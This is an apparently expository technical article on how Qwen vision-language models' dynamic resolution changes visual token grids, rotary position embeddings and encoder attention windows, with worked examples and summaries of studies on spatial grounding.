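# How image size changes the spatial mechanisms of a dynamic-resolution vision-language model

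## How one image becomes different token grids at different sizes

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text together and answers in text. Given a photograph of a desk and the question "Where is the cup?", it might answer that the cup is to the left of the laptop. Most of these models have two main parts, a vision encoder and a language backbone. The vision encoder turns small squares of the image into vectors, which are lists of numbers describing what each square shows. The language backbone is a language model that receives those vectors and the words of the question in one sequence and writes the answer. Each vector that the encoder passes to the backbone is called a visual token, and the token grid is the arrangement of these tokens in rows and columns over the image.

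The encoder and the backbone are both transformers, which are stacks of layers that each update the vectors from the layer below. Each layer contains several attention heads. For each token, a head computes weights over other tokens and adds information from them in proportion to those weights. If a head puts most of its weight on the tokens covering the cup, it moves information about the cup to the position where the model is forming its answer.

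Interpretability researchers try to identify what each of these components does. For spatial questions, they study grounding, the matching of a word or phrase to the image region it refers to. Some studies identify a few grounding heads, whose attention falls on the right region, while others assign a role to a band of layers, such as carrying object positions. Many illustrate their results with attribution maps, which show how much each part of the image contributed to an output. Most studies don't repeat the measurement with the same image at a second size, so they don't test whether the heads or layers that locate objects at one size also do so at another in the same model.

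Older models resized every image to one fixed resolution, often 224 by 224 pixels, before encoding it. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) dropped that step in *Qwen2-VL*. Their model, from Alibaba's Qwen team, uses dynamic resolution, which means it processes each image at close to its original size. The number of visual tokens therefore varies with the image, while the model's weights stay the same.

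In *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026) resized images from four high-resolution benchmarks to preset sizes, left each model's preprocessing unchanged, and counted the visual tokens that entered the backbone. Going from a 224-pixel to a 2,048-pixel setting multiplied the count by between 34 and 88 in the Qwen models they tested, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL. In InternVL, the median increase was a factor of 1.22. InternVL cuts an image into at most twelve tiles of 448 by 448 pixels and represents each with 256 tokens. It chooses the arrangement of tiles mainly by the image's shape, so the number of tiles did not change for 70.2% of the questions. A result that survives resizing in InternVL is therefore weak evidence that it would survive in Qwen, where resizing changes the input far more.

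### From pixels to visual tokens

Qwen2-VL's preprocessing is deterministic and not learned, so anyone can calculate an image's token grid from its height and width. The released code first rounds each side to the nearest multiple of 28 pixels. An image of 500 by 300 pixels becomes 504 by 308, which changes its aspect ratio slightly, from 1.67 to 1.64. Rounding can also make the number of tokens jump when the image size barely changes. A square image 349 pixels wide is rounded down to 336, and one 351 pixels wide is rounded up to 364, so two extra pixels per side produce 17% more visual tokens.

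Next the code compares the rounded area with a minimum and a maximum number of pixels. If the area is too large, the code shrinks both sides by the same factor,

β = √(height × width / maximum pixels),

and then rounds each side *down* to a multiple of 28, so that the result cannot exceed the maximum. If the area is too small, the code enlarges the image by the corresponding factor and rounds up. Only then does it resample the picture to the chosen height and width, by default with bicubic interpolation, which computes each new pixel as a smooth blend of its old neighbours.

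The encoder divides the resized image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. The same encoder also handles video, in which a patch spans two frames, so the code duplicates a still image. Each patch therefore enters as 1,176 numbers (14 × 14 pixels × 3 colours × 2 identical frames). After encoding, a small network called the merger compresses each block of 2 by 2 neighbouring patches into one vector, the visual token. Each token covers a square 28 pixels on a side, which is why the rounding unit is 28 pixels. One marker precedes the visual tokens and another follows them. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a 224 by 224 image enters the backbone as 66 tokens (8 × 8 visual tokens and the two markers).

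### One photograph at three sizes

For example, a square photograph might be 1,344 pixels on a side, with two smaller copies at 672 and 336 pixels. An object in the photograph measures 56 by 56 pixels in the smallest copy. All three images have sides that are multiples of 28 and areas within the default limits, so they are not resized further.

| Side of image | Patches | Token grid | Visual tokens | Object width | Tokens on the object |
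|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 336 pixels | 24 × 24 | 12 × 12 | 144 | 56 pixels | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| 672 pixels | 48 × 48 | 24 × 24 | 576 | 112 pixels | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| 1,344 pixels | 96 × 96 | 48 × 48 | 2,304 | 224 pixels | 8 × 8 = 64 |

Doubling the image's side length quadruples the number of tokens, both for the whole image and for the object. The object always fills one thirty-sixth of the image, but the grid divides it more finely in larger copies. In the smallest copy, one token covers a quarter of the object, such as the upper left part of a cup with some of the rim. In the largest, one token covers a sixty-fourth of it, perhaps a patch of plain glaze that doesn't show what the object is.

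These object counts assume that the object's edges fall on grid lines, which seldom happens in real photographs. Suppose the object starts 14 pixels from the top and left edges of the smallest copy. It then touches nine tokens, in three rows and three columns, and most of them also contain background. Doubling the image moves the object's edge to pixel 28, which is on a grid line, and the object now exactly covers a 4 by 4 block of tokens. The count rises from 9 to 16, well short of a fourfold increase, and the proportion of mixed tokens drops sharply. Alignment affects small objects most, so a study that compares image sizes using small objects is partly comparing how well they happen to line up with the grid.

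The same token number also refers to different places in the image at different grid sizes. The visual tokens enter the backbone row by row, so the token directly below a given one comes 12 places later in the smallest grid and 48 places later in the largest. Counting from zero, token 30 is halfway across the third row of the 12 by 12 grid, a quarter of the way across the second row of the 24 by 24 grid, and still in the top row of the 48 by 48 grid. If an experiment records the object tokens as a list of numbers at one size, the same list will cover a different part of the picture at another size. The backbone also receives each token's row and column through a rotary position embedding, and these values span a wider range as the grid grows.

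### What the pixel limits do

This holds only between the minimum and the maximum. The model card for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL lists a default range of 4 to 16,384 visual tokens per image, or 3,136 to 12,845,056 pixels. The largest square image that fits without shrinking is therefore 3,584 pixels on a side, which gives a grid of 128 by 128 tokens. Preprocessing shrinks larger images to fit the limit, so they lose their extra detail and gain no tokens. For example, a square image 5,376 pixels on a side is also reduced to 3,584.

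Few photographs reach that ceiling, but many users lower it. The same card suggests a range of 256 to 1,280 tokens to balance speed and memory, and gives another example in which both limits equal 50,176 pixels, or 64 tokens. The effect on the running example is considerable:

| Side of image | Default limits (4 to 16,384 tokens) | Suggested range (256 to 1,280) | Both limits at 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
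| 336 pixels | 12 × 12 = 144 | 16 × 16 = 256 | 8 × 8 = 64 |
| 672 pixels | 24 × 24 = 576 | 24 × 24 = 576 | 8 × 8 = 64 |
| 1,344 pixels | 48 × 48 = 2,304 | 35 × 35 = 1,225 | 8 × 8 = 64 |
| 5,376 pixels | 128 × 128 = 16,384 | 35 × 35 = 1,225 | 8 × 8 = 64 |

Under the suggested range, preprocessing enlarges the smallest copy to 448 pixels and shrinks the 1,344-pixel original to 980, which reduces the difference in their token counts from sixteenfold to less than fivefold. The object is then about 2.7 tokens wide in the smallest copy and 5.8 in the largest, so it no longer lines up with the token grid. With both limits set to 64 tokens, every version of the photograph produces the same grid, so finding identical grounding heads across all four files would not show whether image size affects them.

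The limits of 3,136 and 12,845,056 pixels come from the configuration files released with the model. The image-processor code has its own default maximum of 1,280 tokens, which applies when someone builds the processor without those files. Two papers could therefore both report "default settings" and differ almost thirteenfold in the largest grid they allow. At least one published configuration for the Qwen2.5-VL processor sets the maximum at 64 tokens. Newer configuration files store the limits as "shortest_edge" and "longest_edge", although the numbers are areas. Because these limits vary, the size of the image file is a poor guide to the token grid the model received. The processor returns the patch grid along with the pixels, and halving the patch grid's height and width gives the token grid.

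### Four ways to change the size of an input

Four operations change an image's size. Upscaling interpolates extra pixels between the existing ones, and downscaling merges pixels into fewer. Padding places the unchanged picture on a larger blank canvas, and cropping keeps one window of the picture and discards the rest. The four operations compare as follows for the same object under the default limits.

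| Operation | Detail | Object's share of the image | All visual tokens | Tokens on the object | Aspect ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upscaling, 336 to 672 pixels | None added | 1/36, unchanged | 144 to 576 | 4 to 16 | Kept if both sides grow alike |
| Downscaling, 1,344 to 336 pixels | Lost everywhere | 1/36, unchanged | 2,304 to 144 | 64 to 4 | Kept if both sides shrink alike |
| Padding, 336 pixels on a 672-pixel canvas | Unchanged | 1/36 to 1/144 | 144 to 576 | 4, unchanged | Picture's kept; canvas's may change |
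| Cropping, a 336-pixel window from 672 pixels | Unchanged inside the window | 1/36 to 1/9 | 576 to 144 | 16, unchanged | Set by the window |

Upscaling and padding both produce a 24 by 24 grid, or 576 tokens. The object covers sixteen of those tokens after upscaling but only four after padding, because the tokens that padding adds are blank. If a head's behaviour changes in one case but not the other, the number of tokens cannot fully explain the change.

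Detail has to be considered separately from token count because the two usually rise and fall together. Lettering 12 pixels high in the 1,344-pixel original is 3 pixels high in the smallest copy, too small to read. Upscaling that copy back to 1,344 pixels restores the 48 by 48 grid but leaves the lettering blurred. The enlargement has the same token grid as the original, so comparing those two shows the effect of detail. It also contains the same information as the small copy, so any difference between the enlargement and that copy comes from the grid. Comparing only the original and the small copy would mix the two effects.

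Padding or cropping a picture preserves its division into visual tokens only if the picture's offset on the canvas, or the corner of the cropping window, is a multiple of 28 pixels in both directions. An offset of 14 pixels keeps the same patches but changes how the merger groups them, and an offset that is not a multiple of 14 moves the patch edges. Even with a correct offset, the encoder's output for those patches may differ, because its attention mixes in information from other parts of the image, some of which are blank after padding. Padding can also push the image over the maximum token count. With a limit of 1,280 tokens, a 672-pixel picture on a 1,344-pixel canvas is scaled down with the canvas, and the object shrinks from 112 pixels wide to about 82, even though the researcher meant to keep its size unchanged.

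The limits scale both sides of an image by the same factor, so its aspect ratio usually stays the same apart from rounding. The ratio can change when the user specifies an exact height and width. Qwen's example of this option uses a height of 280 pixels and a width of 420, which gives a grid of 10 rows by 15 columns. A square photograph resized to those dimensions becomes 1.5 times as wide as it is high. Circles become ellipses and horizontal distances grow relative to vertical ones, which is unwelcome in a study of spatial mechanisms.

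### Later Qwen models

Qwen2.5-VL kept the 14-pixel patches, the 2 by 2 merger and the default limits, so every grid above also applies to it. However, the Qwen team trained a new encoder from scratch at native resolution and gave it windowed attention, which confines much of the mixing between patches to local regions.

Qwen3-VL changed the patch width to 16 pixels, so after the merger each visual token covers 32 by 32 pixels. Its default limits on image size correspond to 64 and 16,384 tokens. In the running example, the 1,344- and 672-pixel images now give grids of 42 by 42 and 21 by 21. The 336-pixel copy would be 10.5 tokens wide, but the code rounds exact halves to the nearest even number, so it shrinks the image to 320 pixels and produces a 10 by 10 grid, in which the object is about 1.7 tokens wide. Matching Qwen2.5-VL's grids of 12, 24 and 48 tokens a side would take images of 384,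 768 and 1,536 pixels a side, so a comparison of the two models can match pixels or tokens, but not both.

The Qwen3-VL encoder also handles position differently. Qwen2-VL's encoder used only rotary positions, which apply to a grid of any size without adjustment. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) by the Qwen Team, the newer encoder starts from SigLIP-2, an existing image model, and combines rotary positions with a table of learned position vectors. The model interpolates this table, stretching or compressing it to cover however many patches there are. Image size therefore affects the position signal inside the encoder in a second way that Qwen2-VL lacks. The backbone changed too. It allocates rotary frequencies differently and uses a mechanism called DeepStack to add encoder features to its first three layers.

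The newest release is Qwen4-35B-A3B, whose weights Alibaba published on December 4, 2026. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes a model that accepts text, images and video and combines linear with sparse attention to save memory on long sequences. The announcement doesn't include the number of pixels per token. Because that number has already changed from 28 to 32, it is safer to calculate it from the patch and merge sizes in the model's processor configuration than to assume it. The attention design may be a bigger obstacle. Sparse attention computes weights for only some pairs of tokens, and linear attention normally computes no full table of weights, so a method that finds grounding heads by reading such tables will probably need rebuilding before anyone can test whether its results hold across image sizes. Outsiders cannot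 run that test on the larger Qwen4-Max because Alibaba has kept its weights closed, unlike those of earlier Qwen flagships (Stan, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, 2026).

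## How rotary positions change with the size of the grid

Attention heads compare tokens by their content, so without position information they would compare a cup and a laptop the same way whether the cup was above or below the laptop. Qwen's language backbones encode positions with a rotary position embedding (RoPE), which makes attention depend on how far apart two tokens are. RoPE measures this distance in tokens, not as a fraction of the image's size. If the same photograph produces a 12 by 12 grid at one size and a 48 by 48 grid at another, the cup and the laptop are four times as far apart in the larger grid.

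### The rotation formula

To work out how much one token attends to another, a head derives a query vector from the first token and a key vector from the second, and multiplies them to get a score. RoPE acts just before that multiplication. It splits each vector into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. At position m, pair i turns by m × θᵢ radians, where

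θᵢ = b^(−2i/d).

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, b is a fixed number called the base, and i runs from 0 to d/2 − 1. Pair 0 turns by one radian (about 57 degrees) per position, and each later pair turns more slowly than the one before. Fast pairs suit relations between nearby tokens, and slow pairs suit relations between distant tokens, as Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Revisiting Multimodal Positional Encoding in Vision–Language Models*, a study from the Qwen team and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

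For a query at position m and a key at position n, the score (apart from a constant scaling factor) is

score = Σᵢ |qᵢ| |kᵢ| cos(φᵢ + (n − m)θᵢ),

where |qᵢ| and |kᵢ| are the lengths of the two arrows in pair i and φᵢ is the angle between them before rotation. The positions enter only through the difference n − m, so moving both tokens along by 100 places changes nothing. The head then turns scores into weights with an exponential function. Adding 0.1 to one token's score raises its weight by about 10% relative to the others.

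### Three positions for each token

Ordinary RoPE numbers tokens in sequence order, so horizontal neighbours in an image would always be one position apart, while the distance between vertical neighbours would grow with the width of the grid. Wang and colleagues avoided this in Qwen2-VL with M-RoPE, which gives every token three positions, for time, height and width. All three are equal for a text token, so M-RoPE is identical to ordinary RoPE for text.

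Suppose an image starts at position s. The token in row r and column c, both counted from zero, gets the position (s, s + r, s + c). The time position stays at s because a still image is a single moment. For a grid of H rows and W columns, text resumes at s + max(H, W), one place after the largest position in the image. In the following example, the image starts at position 10, and the top left corner of the cup is a third of the way down the photograph and two thirds of the way across.

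| | 12 by 12 grid | 48 by 48 grid |
|---|---|---|
| Position range on height and width | 10 to 21 | 10 to 57 |
| Token at the cup's top left corner | (10, 14, 18) | (10, 26, 42) |
| First token after the image | (22, 22, 22) | (58, 58, 58) |
| Offset between those two tokens | (12, 8, 4) | (48, 32, 16) |

All three offsets quadruple. The question comes after the image in this example, so a larger grid moves it further from every visual token. The bottom right token is the least affected. It is one position away from the text in height and width at either size, but its offset in time still grows from 12 to 48. M-RoPE keeps these distances much shorter than ordinary RoPE would, because the 2,304 tokens of the large grid use only 48 positions.

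The image's shape matters too, because the longer side of the grid determines where the text begins. After a grid of 10 rows and 15 columns, text starts at s + 15. The last column is then one position from the text on the width axis, and the bottom row is six positions away on the height axis.

Padding and upscaling also affect these offsets differently. If a picture of 12 by 12 tokens is padded to 24 by 24 and stays in the top left corner, its tokens keep their positions and only the text after it moves, from s + 12 to s + 24. Upscaling the picture to 24 by 24 tokens moves the text by the same amount but also doubles the offsets inside the picture.

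### How far height and width turn

M-RoPE assigns each rotating pair to one of the three axes, and the choice has a large effect on how much a change of grid size can alter attention. In the original version, time gets the fastest pairs, height the middle ones and width the slowest, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving GUI Grounding with Explicit Position-to-Coordinate Mapping*. (The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* calls h "horizontal" and w "vertical", which is the reverse of height and width. In the coordinates above, h counts rows and w counts columns.)

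The rotation sizes follow from the released settings. A Qwen2-VL configuration file on Hugging Face specifies 12 heads for vectors of 1,536 numbers, so each head has 128 numbers, or 64 pairs. The first 16 pairs go to time, the next 24 to height and the last 24 to width, with a base of 1,000,000. A Qwen2.5-VL configuration on Hugging Face has the same split and base. Counting from zero, the fastest height pair is number 16, which turns by 1,000,000^(−16/64), or 0.0316, radians per row. The fastest width pair is number 40, which turns by 0.000178 radians per column.

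Qwen3-VL instead assigns the pairs in rotation. Documentation from Amazon Web Services gives the order as time, height, width, repeated until height and width have 20 pairs each, with the last four pairs going to time. A third-party model built on Qwen3-VL and posted on Hugging Face has the same split in its configuration, again with 64 pairs, and a base of 5,000,000. Height starts at pair 1 and width at pair 2.

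Opposite edges are 11 positions apart in the small grid and 47 in the large one. Multiplying these distances by the fastest frequency on each axis gives the largest rotation between any two tokens of the image. The table is an original calculation from these settings, not a measurement on a running model.

| Model and axis | Radians per position, fastest pair | Across a 12 by 12 grid | Across a 48 by 48 grid |
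|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, height | 0.0316 | 0.35 | 1.49 |
| Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, width | 0.000178 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Qwen3-VL, height | 0.786 | 8.6 | 36.9 |
| Qwen3-VL, width | 0.618 | 6.8 | 29.0 |

In the two older models, a token's width position causes very little rotation. Even if the fastest width pair contributed 10 to a score, moving a token from one edge of the small grid to the other would change that contribution by at most 0.02, and so change the token's weight by about 2%. In the large grid, the weight would change by about 9%. At the default maximum of 128 by 128 tokens, the largest width rotation is 0.023 radians, or 1.3 degrees. Height position causes rotations of up to 20 degrees in the small grid and 85 degrees in the large one, enough to change a score considerably.

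But Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL can answer questions about left and right, so most of their information about columns probably reaches the backbone by another route. The most likely route is the content of the visual tokens, because the vision encoder applies its own rotary positions. *Reading Images Like Texts* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analyses these positions. The order of the sequence may also help, because each token in the backbone can attend only to those before it.

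Training experiments fit this account. Huang and colleagues combined Qwen2.5-VL's vision encoder with a Qwen2.5 language model and trained the combination several times, changing only the position method. They measured grounding on the RefCOCO benchmarks, in which a model reads a phrase such as "the man in the red hat" and draws a box round the object. The average score was 73.48 with ordinary RoPE and 73.69 with the original M-RoPE. Ordinary RoPE turns its fastest pair by a full radian from one column to the next, more than 5,000 times as far as M-RoPE does, so losing nearly all of that rotation did not lower the score. Interleaving the pairs without changing the positions raised it to 74.40. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, who mainly propose explicit coordinate markers called RULER tokens, also compared the original and interleaved allocations in a version of M-RoPE without the time axis. Interleaving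 improved accuracy on three screenshot benchmarks by only 0.2 to 0.5 points. A better range of rotations on the width axis therefore helps, but models trained without it do nearly as well.

Because the allocation is uneven, if resizing changes spatial behaviour in Qwen2-VL or Qwen2.5-VL by changing the rotations inside the image, it should change judgements of above and below more than judgements of left and right. An equal effect on both would suggest another cause, such as the encoder's features or the number of tokens.

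The prediction does not hold for Qwen3-VL, where both axes have pairs that turn quickly. Its fastest height pair completes a turn every eight rows, so it gives almost the same angle for an offset of nine rows as for an offset of one. The small grid is little more than one turn high, and the large grid nearly six. Slower pairs can still separate the two offsets, but the same object distance produces a quite different pattern of angles at the two sizes. The Qwen team made this change for long videos, not for still images of different sizes. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, the uneven allocation had harmed the understanding of long videos, where time needs slow pairs as well as fast ones.

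Speeding up the spatial pairs further lowered scores in tests by Huang and colleagues, even though images span far fewer positions than long texts. When they reduced the base for height and width from 1,000,000 to 10,000, the average score on image benchmarks fell from 66.65 to 60.15, and the grounding score fell from 75.85 to 74.13. They attribute the loss to a mismatch with the language model's original training, in which it learned to use each pair at one particular speed.

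### Removing positions from a released model

Resizing an image changes both the rotations between visual tokens and the rotations between text and visual tokens. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Disentangling Multimodal Rotary Positional Embedding in Vision-Language Models*, though without resizing any images. They let each visual token take either its usual position, (s, s + r, s + c), or a neutral position, (s, s, s), shared by every token of the image. They could then use neutral positions when text tokens attend to visual tokens, when visual tokens attend to each other, in both cases or in neither.

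They first applied the four settings to the released Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters, without further training. Grounding again refers to accuracy on RefCOCO, where a box counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box, the area they share divided by the total area they cover, is at least 0.5. The last two columns are averages over ten benchmarks of general visual understanding and four of spatial understanding. All figures are percentages.

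| Neutral positions in | Grounding, 2B | Grounding, 4B | Grounding, 8B | General visual, 8B | Spatial, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 82.4 | 87.1 | 86.1 | 78.4 | 49.7 |
| Text-to-image attention | 82.5 | 87.0 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 50.1 |
| Image-to-image attention | 18.5 | 16.3 | 5.3 | 74.1 | 48.6 |
| Both | 18.7 | 16.4 | 5.3 | 73.7 | 48.4 |

Using neutral positions in text-to-image attention made almost no difference. Attention from a question word such as "cup" therefore does not need rotations to encode each visual token's row and column, and presumably relies on the tokens' content. Removing the rotations between visual tokens reduced the 8B model's accuracy at drawing boxes from 86.1% to 5.3%, but scores on the spatial benchmarks fell by only about one point. Those scores were near 50%, which left less room to fall, and judging a relation between two objects may also require less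 exact positions than writing down the corners of a box.

A second experiment shows that a model can ground objects even when its backbone does not encode the layout of the image. Liu and colleagues built new 2B and 4B models on the Qwen3-VL design, starting from its trained vision encoder and the plain Qwen3 language models, and trained a separate copy under each setting. They repeated the training with three random seeds. The results include a stricter test, in which the boxes must overlap by at least 90%.

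| Neutral positions in | 2B, IoU 0.5 | 2B, IoU 0.9 | 4B, IoU 0.5 | 4B, IoU 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 82.5 | 19.3 | 86.4 | 28.0 |
| Text-to-image attention | 82.9 | 20.5 | 86.5 | 29.2 |
| Image-to-image attention | 82.2 | 18.6 | 85.9 | 23.9 |
| Both | 82.8 | 18.9 | 86.2 | 26.2 |

At the looser threshold, the removal that had lowered the released 4B model's score by 70.8 points now lowered the score by half a point, about as much as scores vary between seeds. This is probably because the released model had learned to work with particular rotations, so taking them away afterwards gave every layer inputs unlike any in its training. A model that never has the rotations can learn to use other sources, above all the position information that the encoder has already put into the visual tokens. The first experiment therefore measures how much a finished model *relies* on the rotations,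 and the second measures how much a model needs them. The 4B model's loss of 4.1 points at the strict threshold suggests that this need is modest and mostly concerns precision.

In these retrained models, neutral text-to-image positions helped slightly, adding 1.2 points at the strict threshold for both model sizes. The gains were larger with two other ways of arranging positions and frequencies. With VideoRoPE, the 2B model gained 2.8 points and the 4B model gained 1.4. With HoPE, the 2B model gained 9.1 points and the 4B model gained 7.3. Those comparisons used one seed each. A 4B model with a third variant, IL-RoPE, gained 1.5 points.

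Released Qwen3-VL models depend heavily on the rotations between visual tokens, and these are the rotations that grow with the grid. But enlarging the grid is a much milder intervention than giving all visual tokens the same position, because dynamic-resolution models are trained on many grid sizes but never with all visual tokens in one position. The collapse to 5.3% is therefore weak evidence about how much accuracy or head behaviour would change between 12 by 12 and 48 by 48 tokens.

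Liu and colleagues trained with dynamic resolution up to 1,048,576 pixels, or a grid of 32 by 32 tokens for a square image, but they did not vary the size of the same image or break their results down by size. Their neutral setting puts every visual token at (s, s, s), but the first text token is still 12 positions away on all axes after the small grid and 48 after the large one. The experiment therefore shows that *differences* between visual tokens in their offset from the text are nearly irrelevant in Qwen3-VL, but it does not test whether shifting all of those offsets together would matter. It also did not include Qwen2-VL or Qwen2.5-VL, whose width rotations are so small that making them neutral should have little effect.

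### Holding the text at a fixed distance

Several researchers regard the growing distance between text and image as a flaw and have designed encodings to remove it. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Circle-RoPE* that M-RoPE places a question word closer to the bottom right of an image than to the top left, regardless of what the question is about. Their method moves the visual tokens onto a circle perpendicular to the line of text positions and centered on it. Each text token is then at the same straight-line distance from every visual token, while the visual tokens remain spread out around the circle.

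Fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL with Circle-RoPE in alternate layers gave an average score of 58.46 on five benchmarks, compared with 57.46 for the same fine-tuning with M-RoPE. In a separate comparison, giving all visual tokens one shared position also made the distances equal, but it lowered the average from 56.76 to 54.67. This suggests that equal distances help little if the positions no longer encode the layout of the image.

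Liu and colleagues object that equal distance is the wrong target. RoPE rotates each pair according to the offset on one axis, so two visual tokens can be the same straight-line distance from a word and still receive different rotations. A scheme that gives each token a single set of positions can make text-to-image rotations the same for all visual tokens only if the image has no internal layout. This is because the rotation from visual token a to visual token b equals the rotation from a to a text token x followed by the rotation from x to b. If a and b have the same rotation relative to x, these two rotations cancel, leaving none between a and b. Liu and colleagues therefore needed one set of positions for text-to-image attention and another for image-to-image attention in their own experiment.

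Independent tests of Circle-RoPE gave mixed results. Huang and colleagues trained it alongside other methods, and it averaged 74.96 on grounding, above M-RoPE's 73.69, but scored 60.16 on image benchmarks, below M-RoPE's 61.90. They suspect that it puts too much distance between text and image. In a separate test, they increased that distance to match ordinary RoPE. The score on DocVQA, a benchmark of questions about scanned documents, dropped from 83.72 to 70.43, and the model wrote fluent text that had little to do with the image. Too little distance also caused problems. VideoRoPE centres the image on the line of text positions, so the positions of a large image can overlap with those of the answer. With that layout, the DocVQA score was 60.13, and the model sometimes repeated one character endlessly. M-RoPE avoids the overlap at any grid size by starting the text after the largest image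 position.

The best evidence that distance from the text weakens attention to an image comes from tests at much longer distances. In *Beyond Sequential Distance*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) inserted up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant text between an image and the question about it, and attention to the image fell steadily. Some of the fall is dilution, since the extra text takes up some of the attention, but they attribute part of it to RoPE, whose upper limit on the attention score tends to shrink with distance. The score can still vary below that limit, and a model can learn queries and keys that partly compensate. Their remedy, DIPE, treats every text token in a passage as if it were at the passage's first position whenever it attends to an image. Attention within the text and within the image still uses the usual positions.

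With 8,000 tokens of irrelevant text, DIPE raised the average over 19 benchmarks from 44.69 to 48.79 for a model with M-RoPE, and from 46.50 to 48.51 for one with interleaved pairs. Both versions of each model had the same extra text, so dilution cannot explain the difference. When the question directly followed the image, DIPE made almost no difference. The model with interleaved pairs scored 51.4 with DIPE and 51.5 without it. Going from a 12 by 12 to a 48 by 48 grid moves the text by 36 positions, less than a two-hundredth of the distance in the 8,000-token test. A gradual weakening with distance is therefore unlikely to explain much of the effect of resizing a single image. A head that relies on the fastest time pairs could still respond to the shift, because the first pair turns by 36 more radians, nearly six full turns. None of these studies tested for that.

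Neither remedy would make positions fully independent of image size. DIPE keeps the distance constant as the *text* grows, but the passage after an image still begins at s + 12 or s + 48, so DIPE's fixed point moves with the grid. Circle-RoPE comes closer if the circle has a fixed radius, because the position range is then the same for every image. Wang, Guo and colleagues got their best results with a radius of 10. Letting the radius grow with the grid lowered the average in both settings they tried, and one of the two results was below the original model's. But with a fixed radius, a larger image puts more tokens on the same circle. At a radius of 10, neighbours on the circle are on average 0.44 positions apart for 144 tokens and 0.03 for 2,304, so the model would have to distinguish visual tokens by much smaller rotations in the larger image.

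## Which layers carry spatial information, and whether that depends on image size

Liu, Zhang and colleagues retrained models without rotary positions between visual tokens, and the models could still ground objects, presumably by using position information from the vision encoder. The encoder is therefore the first place to look for layers that handle spatial information. It is also the first place where image size could matter, because only some of its layers attend across the whole image.

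### How far one encoder layer reaches

In Qwen2-VL's encoder, each 14-pixel patch can attend to every other patch in the image at every layer. The encoder uses two-dimensional RoPE, with rotations for both rows and columns. The computation needed for full attention grows with the square of the number of patches, so the Qwen team redesigned the encoder for Qwen2.5-VL to reduce it. According to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), only four of the new encoder's 32 layers use full attention (layers 7, 15, 23 and 31, counting from zero). The other 28 use windowed attention, in which a patch attends only to patches in its own window. A window measures at most 112 by 112 pixels, or 8 by 8 patches, however large the image is.

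This gives the following shares for the photograph in the running example. The last column assumes that the object's edges line up with the windows.

| Side of image | Patches | Windows | Share of the image in one window | Object occupies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 336 pixels | 24 × 24 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 1/9 | a quarter of one window |
| 672 pixels | 48 × 48 | 6 × 6 = 36 | 1/36 | one window |
| 1,344 pixels | 96 × 96 | 12 × 12 = 144 | 1/144 | four windows |

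In the smallest copy of the image, one window holds a whole object, such as a cup, and some of its surroundings. In the largest, the cup's left and right halves lie in different windows and cannot exchange information until layer 7. Any step that needs the whole cup could therefore happen before layer 7 in the smallest copy, but only from layer 7 onward in the largest.

Layers 0 to 6 process each window as if it were a separate image 112 pixels wide. If the 336-pixel picture is padded and its offset is a multiple of 112 pixels, those layers should therefore compute the same vectors for it. An offset of 28 pixels would keep the visual tokens intact but divide the picture into different windows. Upscaling may also change the vectors, because each window then shows a smaller part of the scene.

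Rotary attention scores depend only on the offsets between patches, and no information passes between windows before layer 7. Until then, identical windows on the left and right of the image therefore have the same vectors. Position within the whole image can enter only through the full-attention layers, where each patch attends to 576 patches in the smallest copy and 9,216 in the largest. Training at native resolution should help the encoder's final output stay reliable across image sizes, but it doesn't guarantee that each layer has the same function at every size.

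Qwen3-VL's encoder interpolates its table of learned position vectors to fit the image, so a patch halfway across gets roughly the same vector at every size. Rotary offsets grow with the number of patches, so a layer that relies mainly on the learned vectors should be less sensitive to image size. DeepStack adds features from intermediate encoder layers to the first backbone layers, so spatial information enters the backbone at more than one point.

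### Position in the background

In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) traced spatial order through five models, including Qwen2-VL-7B, Qwen2-VL-2B and Qwen3-VL-8B. Their simplest images contain three coloured squares in a row or column, and the model has to name, for example, the colour of the square to the left of the green one. Other sets use shapes, pictures of objects, or pairs of photographs joined into one scene. The synthetic images give all three Qwen models a 12 by 12 token grid, with 2 by 2 tokens for each object and two tokens between neighbours. Both the grid and the object size match those of the smallest copy in the running example.

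They began with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal vectors. They trained each probe on object tokens from 90 images to predict whether a token belonged to the left, middle or right object, and the predictions were almost always correct on 30 new images. When they applied the probes to background tokens, those above and below the left square were also classified as "left", so the predictions formed vertical strips running through each object.

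A separate set of probes, one for each encoder layer, shows at which layers this pattern forms in Qwen2-VL-7B. The last three columns give the average probability that the probe assigned to a position, measured on the object at that position, on the background in the same strip, and elsewhere.

| Encoder layer | Accuracy on new images | On the object | On the strip | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
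| 0 | 29.4% | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 91.3% | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 100% | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.25 |

Gemma 3, which adds learned position vectors at the input, already had strips at layer 0. Cui and colleagues suggest that the strips in Qwen2-VL come from its rotary positions. In their explanation, tokens in line with an object attend to it in similar ways, and position information gradually spreads along rows and columns. If so, Qwen2.5-VL could not form strips across the image before layer 7, but they did not test that model. They also did not probe the encoder layers of Qwen3-VL, whose learned position vectors might make it behave more like Gemma 3.

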